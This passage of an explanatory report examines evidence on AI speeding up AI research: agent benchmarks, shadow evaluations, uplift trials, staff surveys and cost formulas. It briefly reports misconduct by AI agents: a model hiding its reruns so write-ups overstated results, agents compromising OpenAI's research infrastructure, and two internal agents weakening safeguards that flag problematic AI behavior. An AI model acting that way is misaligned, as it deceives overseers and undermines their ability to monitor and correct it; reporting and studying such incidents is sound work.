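The test favors the humans because Epoch AI compared the agents with a paper whose method worked, and many research ideas don't. A good researcher with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might also have found nothing. The 15% therefore measures Sol against one successful result, not against a typical researcher. It also comes from a single innovation, although Epoch AI plans to extend the test to others.

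### Two unpublished questions, graded by the people who had answered them

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents no numerical target. They took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent had to answer each question and write its own paper. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

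One question was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect changes in a table of data that make a model's predictions unreliable. The agents ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, separate credits for GPUs, and full internet access. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the data paper a 1, both clear rejections.

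The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. People stepped in only for practical matters, such as a bug in the software that ran the agents. Before the runs, 9 of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The collaborators also gave the agents a median 30% chance of producing a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance.

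The agents' mistakes were mostly errors of judgment. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents dropped the ambitious ideas after small tests on invented or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

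More time or money probably wouldn't have helped, since both agents finished with over half of their $3,000 unspent. An AI reviewer read their drafts about fifteen times, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. It isn't clear how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

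Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, and saw most of the same failures. Sol mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, using up the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly four days idle. Like the Opus agents, it reported its negative result honestly. The same model had hidden its reruns in InnovationEval, possibly because that test, unlike the shadow evaluation, had a score to raise.

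The test calls for caution because it covered only two papers. The graders also knew that an AI system had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the scores weren't borderline, and the team published the reviews so that others can judge. A larger uncertainty is how much work at AI companies resembles these open-ended questions. If most progress comes from improving well-defined scores, failing at open-ended questions matters less.

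Both tests may have left out the strongest system that existed at the time. Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, which may also have lowered its result in InnovationEval. Both tests also covered models that newer ones have since replaced.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight GPUs. The model is a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and has 124 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone can submit faster code, and the contest's history is public, so researchers can compare agents with two years of human effort on a real, if small, research problem.

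From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR used an AI coding tool to classify the records by how original they were. Simple and moderately difficult changes accounted for about 21 of the 31-fold speedup, and some involved little more than switching to a new software library. Importing known techniques sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapting existing work by 3.0, and new inventions by 1.6. But the inventions include Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training, which developers later used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2.

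Four records, all from late 2025 and early 2026, list an AI agent as co-contributor with a person. The agents were specialized research systems from small companies, and all four records were real improvements. One agent, Station, also found that the code had been silently ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months. METR rated none of the four as a deep idea. It adds that this doesn't show agents are less original than people, because there are only four records and recent human records look much the same.

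The average record made training about 4.6% faster. If the agents' records were average, together they sped up training by a factor of about 1.2. But the public history doesn't show how many agent runs failed before one worked, how closely people directed them, or how much computing power they used. METR has since compared agents and people on the speedrun per dollar spent.

### The gaps between a demonstration and net speedup

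Reported successes can mislead when failures go unreported. Kirgis and colleagues describe systems that submit AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. One system, AI Scientist-v2, generated three papers for a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. The failures are public in that case, but a developer could submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. Reviewing is also partly luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, it found that a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

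A measure called cost of pass, which METR describes in a note on ways to score agents, corrects for some of this:

cost of pass = cost of one attempt ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds

At a 10% success rate, a result costs ten times as much as the successful run alone, before counting the work of telling successes from failures. That work was substantial in InnovationEval.

Contamination means that a model has already seen the answer, or something close to it, in its training data. Starting an agent from the latest speedrun record prevents it from copying earlier records, but it may still know the published research that the next record would draw on. Contamination matters a great deal for claims that AI can invent, but less for claims about speedup, because an agent that correctly applies a known method saves a researcher the same time wherever it learned the method. Most of the speedrun's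 progress came from known methods.

Automatic scoring makes research look easier to hand over to AI than it is. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None reached the standard expected of an employee, including the two that had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

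Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons with how AI performs inside companies. At an 80% success rate, he finds that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports from its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. His comparison uses horizons estimated from models' general benchmark scores, so the extrapolation could explain some of the difference. But a factor of 33 is hard to attribute to that alone, and METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work.

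Small-scale results can mislead in either direction. A trick that speeds up a 124-million-parameter model may do nothing for one a thousand times larger. But some ideas, such as transformers, help more at scale, so a small test would undervalue them.

Announcements also often leave out the human time and computing power used. OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. That is a gross saving, which doesn't account for the time people spent preparing and checking the job or the computing power Sol used. Kirgis and colleagues note that the episode doesn't appear in the 81-page technical document OpenAI published with the models.

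### Why demonstrations may understate what AI adds

Demonstrations have been a good early sign of what agents would soon do routinely. In RE-Bench, the agents of 2024 outperformed experts when given two hours but fell behind when given eight. Two years later, the models METR tests usually match or beat skilled people on similar work. The 2024 agents' lead depended on the short time budget, but anyone who dismissed it for that reason would have been badly unprepared for 2026. InnovationEval may be at the same early stage, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better on it than models from a year earlier would have.

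A test of agents working alone can also miss most of their value to a team. In METR's pilot, people using Fable 5 completed a research task 1.8 times as fast as people using an older model, though Fable 5 alone had achieved no improvement in InnovationEval. METR has guessed that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. If that is even roughly right, AI was speeding up research considerably while still failing to do it alone.

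The shadow evaluations suggest how this could happen. The agents did all the engineering, which can take up much of a project, but failed on decisions that an experienced supervisor could have corrected in a short conversation. The supervisor could have told the personas agent to choose better data, or told the other agent on its first day that six failed attempts prove very little. A grade of 2 out of 6 doesn't measure how many weeks the original authors would have saved by working with the agent from the start.

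But supervision also takes effort, and how much depends on how far people can trust what agents report. The personas agent would have been fairly easy to supervise, because it disclosed its negative results and supplied code to reproduce them. In InnovationEval, a supervisor who relied on the write-ups would have believed that both methods worked, and discovering otherwise required checking the training runs one by one.

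## Researcher uplift: trials and self-reports

The most direct way to measure how much AI helps people at work is to randomly choose which tasks they may use it for, then compare how long the tasks take. METR did this in early 2025 and found that experienced programmers took longer with AI, although they thought it had made them faster. METR tried again later that year with better AI models, but too many programmers refused to work without them. Most estimates since then come from asking people how much AI helps, and their answers range from less than 2 times to about 12 times.

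### The 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks their project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers were paid $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each.

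The programmers listed their tasks before the coin toss, so using AI couldn't change what counted as a task. Earlier field studies, which lacked this safeguard, found that AI raised output by 14 to 51%. But they measured output by counting things like lines of code or code changes, which also go up when people write longer code or split one job into several changes.

The trial estimates the percentage change in completion time:

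S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

If AI halved the time, S would be −50%. Programmers who were allowed to use AI didn't have to, so S measures the effect of having AI available. The times include any rework reviewers asked for. Becker and colleagues adjusted for the programmers' forecasts so that a few hard tasks landing in one group by chance wouldn't distort the result.

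Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The programmers had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%. In terms of speed, the programmers believed AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but the measured figure was 0.84.

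To find out why, Becker and colleagues labeled 143 hours of screen recordings and examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or unclear evidence on the rest. Several of the likely causes were specific to the setting, such as the programmers' close knowledge of their code and their projects' strict standards. Most of the programmers also used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are long out of date. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The more lasting result may be that experienced people misjudged AI's effect on their own work by 39 percentage points, even just after doing it.

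### Why METR couldn't repeat it

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports an S of −18% for the returning programmers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (interval −15% to +9%). These are speedups of about 1.22 and 1.04, and both intervals include zero.

METR doesn't trust these numbers, mainly because the trial left out some programmers and tasks. More programmers than before declined to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

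For example, a programmer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to seven of them and cuts the other three to 12 minutes each. Her total falls from 20 hours to 14.6, so the true S is −27%. If she keeps the three tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured S will be zero.

Other problems were smaller but harder to correct for. Some participants were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one task while working on another, so they couldn't say how long either had taken. Some said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, which comparing times wouldn't measure.

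METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound on the real speedup. But it had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, so AI's usefulness was not the only reason people declined. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable", but says the data suggest that newer models do speed programmers up materially. That seems right about the direction of the effect, but the trial provides very little evidence about its size. The more AI helps, the harder it is to recruit people for this kind of trial, and the people most likely to refuse are the heavy users whose speedup matters most for AI research.

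### What people say when asked

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. To measure speed, METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. To measure value, it asked how many months they would have needed to produce equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they could have produced without AI.

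Anthropic asked its technical staff how much Mythos Preview, a model it hadn't released, raised their productivity. The model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, reports an uplift of about 4x "relative to zero AI assistance". According to METR, this figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people. Redwood Research objected that Anthropic hadn't published the question or said how long people spent answering it. The highest figure, about 12x, comes from Cotra, who attributes it to informal self-reports by Anthropic staff using internal models. Her post doesn't give the wording of the question or the number of people who answered.

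| Who answered | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 349 technical workers, early 2026 | Value of their work with AI, asked three ways | Medians from 1.4 to 2 |
| The same 349 | Speed on their tasks | Median of 3 |
| About 130 Anthropic staff, spring 2026 | "Productivity uplift" from Mythos Preview | Geometric mean of about 4 |
| Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | Uplift from internal models, wording unpublished | About 12 |

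The same person can honestly give very different answers to these questions. METR's example is an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to make a website that would have taken 30 times as long, or 120 hours, by hand. AI doesn't help with the other 36 hours. The week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, so the academic is 3.9 times as fast. But the academic would never have spent three weeks on a website. If the website is worth as much as 8 hours of ordinary work, the whole week is worth 44 ordinary hours, and AI has made it only 1.1 times as valuable.

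Tasks that nobody would have done without AI are common. The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity* describes an August 2025 survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers, and gives 27% as these tasks' share of Claude-assisted work. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff think of the tasks they do now, with AI, when they estimate their productivity. If so, the 4 and the 12 are closer to METR's speed question than to its value questions. Value estimates can also be wrong, because they are harder to think about. The answers to METR's questions about months and fractions didn't match, though they should have, since someone who needs two months to do a month's work could have produced half the value.

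The reported uplift also depends on the type of average. A geometric mean is found by multiplying all n answers together and taking the nth root. Suppose four people report an uplift of 2 and a fifth reports 64. The median is 2, the geometric mean is 4 and the ordinary average is 14.4. METR reports medians and Anthropic reported a geometric mean, so some of the gap between their figures could come from a few people who reported very large uplifts. Some of the gap is probably real, because Anthropic's staff had a stronger model than METR's respondents could use.

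### How far to trust the answers

Only the 2025 trial has compared people's beliefs about their speedup with measured results on the same tasks. Participants overstated their speedup by a factor of about 1.5. If the same error still applied, the self-reports of 4 and 12 would fall to 2.7 and 8, but nobody knows whether it does now that people have much more experience with much better tools. Redwood Research made a larger correction for Mythos Preview, guessing with low confidence that the labor uplift was 1.55. It thought well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

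METR examined the seven people in its survey who reported a factor of ten or more on at least two value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought this increased speed or quantity rather than value. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more accurate, or it may have led them to overcorrect.

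In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff claimed several times that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it investigated only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that people underrated.

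The survey's sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have unusual views about AI. Respondents also estimated in hindsight that AI had multiplied the value of their work in March 2025 by 1.3. METR's first trial, which was running at that time, measured a slowdown. The participants differed, so both results could be right, but the programmers in the trial had also believed that AI made them faster.

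### METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk survey

Anthropic also relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and its main evidence was the answers of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several flaws in the survey.

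The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at zero. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

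METR also thought the survey's framing might encourage low answers. At the start, employees read that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out. The key question was in a table whose heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

The follow-up was also one-sided. Anthropic asked the five employees who had initially chosen a higher answer to clarify what they meant, but not the eleven who had chosen the lowest, so the follow-up could correct overestimates of the model but not underestimates. Four of the five changed to the lowest answer, and the fifth never answered the question directly. Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, which METR said wrongly counted a missing response as a negative one. METR had seen summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason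 to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests hadn't shown that Opus 4.6 could automate research, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of it doing so. METR would probably have disagreed based on the risk report alone.

Anthropic's response fixed the reporting more than the survey. METR published a second version of its review that assumed Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and restore the word "modest", which the risk report had left out. It still listed the survey's sample size, answer options and framing as problems. When Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview, it skipped the follow-up conversations. One person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to within three months. Anthropic suspected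 that a clarifying conversation would have lowered these numbers, which would mean the employees still didn't agree on what the question meant.

Anthropic gave METR much more information for its October assessment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining staffing and performance data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

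### Designs that might work better

Evaluators can avoid the refusals by comparing successive models, as METR's pilot did with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 on a single task. An evaluator could write roughly 50 new tasks every few months and have engineers do some with the latest model and some with the previous one. At one hour per task and $200 an hour, each round would cost about $10,000 in wages. Each engineer would do a given task only once, because a second attempt would be faster with either model.

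The series would still have no baseline without AI, and multiplying the rounds together would compound their errors. If each round overstated the gain by 10%, five rounds would overstate it by 61%. Overstatement is likely because AI companies train new models on the tasks engineers do today, so a new model will look best on those tasks. The tasks would also need to change as people's work changed, so the combined figure would no longer describe a speedup on any particular job, much as a price index doesn't describe the price of any particular shopping basket.

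Evaluators could get the missing baseline from old tasks that people were timed doing without AI. METR has such times for its time-horizon tasks. But the best models can now do most of the older tasks alone, so a person working with AI would add little, and the result would mostly reflect what the model can do alone.

METR has also considered randomizing people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Participants then couldn't hold back particular tasks. But even more people would refuse to take part, and the trial would be less precise because it would compare a few dozen people instead of hundreds of tasks. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade heavy users to join, but they would still miss gains that take months to appear, and some participants might be out of practice at working without AI.

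Estimating uplift from records of ordinary work doesn't require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) used coding agent transcripts to estimate how much time seven of its technical staff saved in January 2026. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, which the author considered a soft upper bound on the true uplift. The method leaves out work done without agents, and it would count the academic's website in full.

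*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) tracks the same employees over time and finds that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This controls for permanent differences between employees, but not for a new project that leads someone to adopt a tool and also suits it well. The outputs include code, sales and processed contracts. Anthropic has called its own eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Wilmers and colleagues also found that even nontechnical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so some of the extra output may go unread.

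Surveys are still the cheapest option, and better questions would improve them. METR advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased about any one person's work. Redwood Research would rather have a third party question employees who understand the different definitions of uplift, even if those employees aren't typical. METR also wants to resurvey the people who predicted in early 2026 that AI would multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027. They could then be asked whether it had. This would catch people who answer inconsistently, but not those who always exaggerate by the same amount.

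METR suggests asking people how much money they would want in exchange for giving up AI for a month, then taking AI away from some of them at random so that they have a reason to answer carefully. When METR asked without this consequence, the median person said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, but some offered more than their estimated pay. METR also suggests asking employers, because employees don't receive most of the value of what they produce. An employer's price would come closer to measuring net speedup because it would reflect the time staff spend checking and fixing AI's work. But it would also reflect the disruption of suddenly working without AI, which could make the speedup look larger than it is.

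## Overheads: counting every cost of AI research work

Uplift trials mostly measure researchers' time. A company also pays for its agents and for the computers that run their experiments, and announcements seldom report either cost. In fusion, wall-plug gain accounts for all the electricity a machine draws. An equivalent measure for AI research has to include at least eight costs.

| Cost | What it includes | Counted in |
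|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The pieces of text a model reads and writes, which developers sell by the million | Money |
| Experiment compute | The agent's tests, beyond those a person would have run | Money, and time if other people are queuing for the chips |
| Instructing | Explaining the task and its background | Time |
| Waiting | Time when the agent is running and the researcher has nothing else useful to do | Time |
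| Review | Finding out whether the result is right | Time |
| Rework | Repairing or redoing what the agent got wrong | Time |
| Failed runs | Tokens and experiments that lead to nothing | Money |
| Security restrictions | Approvals, shutdowns and slower systems that keep agents contained | Both |

### One formula for time and one for money

For a single task, the speedup in researcher time is

speedup = H ÷ (I + W + R + (1 − p) × F)

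H is how long the task takes by hand. I is the time spent instructing the agent, W is the time spent waiting for it, and R is the time spent reviewing its work. The chance that the agent succeeds is p, and F is how long it takes to recover from a failure. Security restrictions have no separate symbol because they act through the other terms. For example, an extra approval step lengthens I or W.

The formula for money compares the cost of the task by hand with its cost using an agent:

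cost gain = (w × H + E) ÷ (w × T + A + E′)

Here w is the researcher's hourly pay, and T is the researcher's total time with the agent, the denominator of the speedup formula. A is the price of all tokens, including those from failed runs. E is the cost of the experiments a person would run, and E′ is the cost of the experiments when an agent does the work. Both formulas break even at 1, but a task can pass one test and fail the other. For example, an agent that halves the researcher's time on a short task but uses $1,000 of computing power gives a speedup of 2 and a large financial loss.

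### A three-hour task

By OpenAI's estimate, its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, with nobody stepping in. The figure for March was 23%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour task. She spends 15 minutes instructing it and 25 minutes reviewing the result, does other useful work while it runs, and redoes every failure from scratch. The 40 minutes are an assumption. Her average time, in minutes, is

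15 + 0 + 25 + 0.54 × 180 = 137

The speedup is 180 ÷ 137, or about 1.3. Failures account for 97 of the 137 minutes, so even if instructing and reviewing took no time, the speedup couldn't exceed 1 ÷ 0.54, or 1.85. If instructing and reviewing took 83 minutes, she would gain nothing. At the March success rate, the agent would have completed nearly a quarter of her tasks and saved her about a minute per task on average, a speedup of 1.01.

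The result moves a good deal when one assumption changes and the others stay the same:

| Change | Speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 1.31 |
| Instructing and review take 15 minutes in all | 1.60 |
| Instructing and review take 80 minutes in all | 1.02 |
| The agent succeeds 70% of the time | 1.91 |
| The agent succeeds 90% of the time | 3.10 |
| She waits an hour for the agent with nothing else to do | 0.91 |
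| Half the work in each failed attempt is usable | 2.03 |
| Each failure takes 50% longer to fix than the task takes by hand | 0.97 |
| Half the failures need only 30 minutes of help | 1.86 |
| One failure in ten gets past review and later costs a full day | 1.17 |

What happens after a failure matters about as much as how often the agent fails. People can often rescue an agent that gets stuck, so assuming they must redo everything by hand is probably too pessimistic. OpenAI found that in the six months before its September report, more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. The agents' unaided success rate on tasks of that length was therefore less than half their total success rate.

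Errors that get past review have the opposite effect. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts in October, a day after releasing them, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. A mistake in shared research code could spread the same way, and the time lost would be hard to trace to the task that caused it.

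The 1.3 speedup also applies only to tasks that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so better choices of task could explain part of the rise from 23% to 46%. If delegated tasks used to fill half the researcher's week and AI doesn't help with the rest, the overall speedup is only 1.13 by Amdahl's law.

Suppose she earns $150 an hour. The task then costs $450 by hand, while her time with the agent costs $343. The agent saves money only if its tokens and extra experiments cost less than $107. If they cost $20, the cost gain is 1.24, and if they cost $500, it is 0.53.

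### Several agents at once

Running agents on different tasks at the same time can remove the researcher's waiting time, but it doesn't shorten anything else. Suppose each agent takes an hour and she has no other work to do while it runs. With one agent, the speedup is 0.91. With two, she instructs the second while the first is running, and the speedup is 1.13. With four, it is 1.28. With five, she is never idle and the speedup reaches its maximum of 1.31, so a sixth agent would only lengthen her queue of results to review. If keeping track of several jobs adds ten minutes of her time to each, the speedup falls to 1.22.

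Many researchers at OpenAI are already near that limit. In October, more than two thirds of them averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI. Running several agents at once is less common elsewhere. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that just over 10% of all users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more at some point each week.

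The researcher could instead give several agents the same task and use whichever result is right. If each agent's success were independent of the others', the chance that at least one of n agents succeeds would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.46, at least one of three agents would succeed 84% of the time. How much this helps depends on how many results the researcher has to read. If she can recognize a good result, she can stop at the first one. Sometimes she has to read them all, for instance because the agents reach different conclusions and she can't tell which is right by reading just one.

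| Agents on the same task | Speedup if she stops at the first good result | Speedup if she reads them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.70 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 2.02 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 2.40 | 1.21 |
| 12 | 2.59 | 0.57 |

Copies of one model tend to have the same weaknesses, so real failures aren't independent. In the extreme case, if every agent succeeds on the same 46% of tasks and fails on the rest, three agents complete no more tasks than one. The researcher still has to read three bad results whenever they fail, and the speedup drops to 1.10. Parallel attempts therefore help most when results vary by chance between attempts and a program can check the answer, as in RE-Bench.

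### What OpenAI's agents cost

OpenAI has published two sets of figures on how much its researchers use agents. It values their tokens at the API prices it charges outside developers for the same models.

| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher, per day | More than $600 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile, per day | More than $7,000 | $23,000 |
| Agent-workdays | 3.1 per workday of human labor | 5.7 per researcher per day |

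The median daily cost of coding-agent use per researcher at OpenAI quadrupled in about two months. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found the same pace by fitting trends to the company's data. At that rate, the median would reach nearly $10 million per researcher per day after another year, so the growth has to slow. Use had started from a low base, and Johnston and colleagues report that the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

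Spending also rose much faster than the time agents ran, though one figure is a median and the other an average. OpenAI attributes the increase to several factors, including more activity, a shift to more expensive models, and changes in how the models and the software around them behave. A company that measures agent use by spending could therefore report twice the use after switching to a model that costs twice as much.

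These figures are easy to misread. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the $23,000 as a compute bill and as the most that researchers use. But a tenth of them use more, and The Rundown AI notes that list prices don't show what OpenAI pays to run its own models. "Researcher" here means everybody in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

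Even so, list prices allow a rough check on the worked example. At a speedup of 1.31, an eight-hour day produces as much as 10.5 hours without AI. The extra 2.5 hours are worth about $375 at $150 an hour, far less than the $2,400 list price of the median researcher's AI use. To break even at that price, a researcher's time would have to be worth about $960 an hour, or agents would have to make a $150-an-hour researcher three times as productive.

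Several things could explain the gap. Senior AI researchers earn much more than $150 an hour, and their work may be worth more to the company than their pay. OpenAI's real costs may be well below list price. The agents may save more time than the example allows, or do extra work that nobody would have done by hand. Researchers who don't pay for tokens may also use more of them than the results justify. The published figures don't include the cost of a completed task, so we can't use them to tell which of these explanations are right.

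OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is as good as the whole team without them, agents are worth as much as having 1.67 times as many people. The compute answer gives 1.43, if labor and compute are equally important. Both figures are well below the self-reported uplifts of 4 and 12 at Anthropic, perhaps because asking people what they would give up makes them think about value, though the trade was only hypothetical.

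Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If both rates held for three-hour tasks that each needed 40 minutes of instruction and review, the speedups would be 2.3 and 1.03. On four-to-eight-hour tasks of all kinds, the unaided success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. At the October rate, the speedup on a six-hour task would be 1.31 if instruction and review still took 40 minutes, and 1.15 if they took 80. OpenAI's interviewees complained of "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgment, which suggests that review takes at least some of them a substantial amount of time.

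### The July security restrictions

On July 20, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) on its latest models intended for deployment. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

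A two-week stop to all research once in six months would reduce a speedup of 1.31 to about 1.21. The real loss was smaller because other research continued, but measuring only how busy the computers were would understate the loss. OpenAI reports that between July 20 and August 6, most of the computing power for reinforcement-learning experiments on its Astra models went to runs intended to test the safety and security improvements.

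A second set of restrictions followed on August 7, after preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In the next week, the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decrease. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI takes this as evidence that researchers will find other uses for computing power when new controls block the one they had planned. GPU counts don't show whether research slowed, because that depends on how much less valuable the substitute experiments were.

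It is debatable how much of this counts as overhead from using AI for research. The July shutdown clearly does, because agents doing OpenAI's work had caused the problem. The August restrictions were a response to what a new model might be able to do, so a company would face them even if people had built that model without AI. A company that wants to report a high speedup has a reason to claim that as much of its overhead as possible would have arisen without AI doing the research.

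Security also takes people's time. OpenAI's tally of work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, more in absolute terms than any other research area it tracks. EconoTimes reports that the company links this growth to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of the July incident. Some of that work would be worthwhile even without coding agents, but some of it exists because of them. OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

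### METR's expenditure horizon

METR has proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which counts tokens, experiments and human labor in dollars. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which a person would achieve as much improvement as the agent. The agent achieves more than the person at smaller budgets and less at larger ones.

To measure it, METR starts with a problem that has a clear score and that people have already worked on for a long time. It estimates how much human labor each further improvement costs. This gives a straight line, on which twice the money buys twice the improvement. METR then runs an agent from the same starting point and records its best result at each level of spending. Agents usually improve quickly at first and then level off, so the agent's curve starts above the human line and later crosses it. The horizon is the budget B where

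agent's improvement after spending B = B ÷ cost of a 1% improvement by people

METR explains the shape by comparing research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks those apples cheaply, but a second run won't pick as many. A sensible manager would therefore hand the work over to people before the horizon, once another dollar spent on the agent buys less than a dollar spent on a person. METR defines the cost saving as the human labor cost avoided up to that point, minus the amount spent on the agent.

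In July 2026, METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It interviewed two prolific contributors, who estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours and cut the training time by 9.8% in total. It also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, and scaled those estimates up because the contributors had reported 1.58 times as many hours as the model estimated. Both sets of estimates gave roughly 14 to 16 hours of work per 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that is about $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

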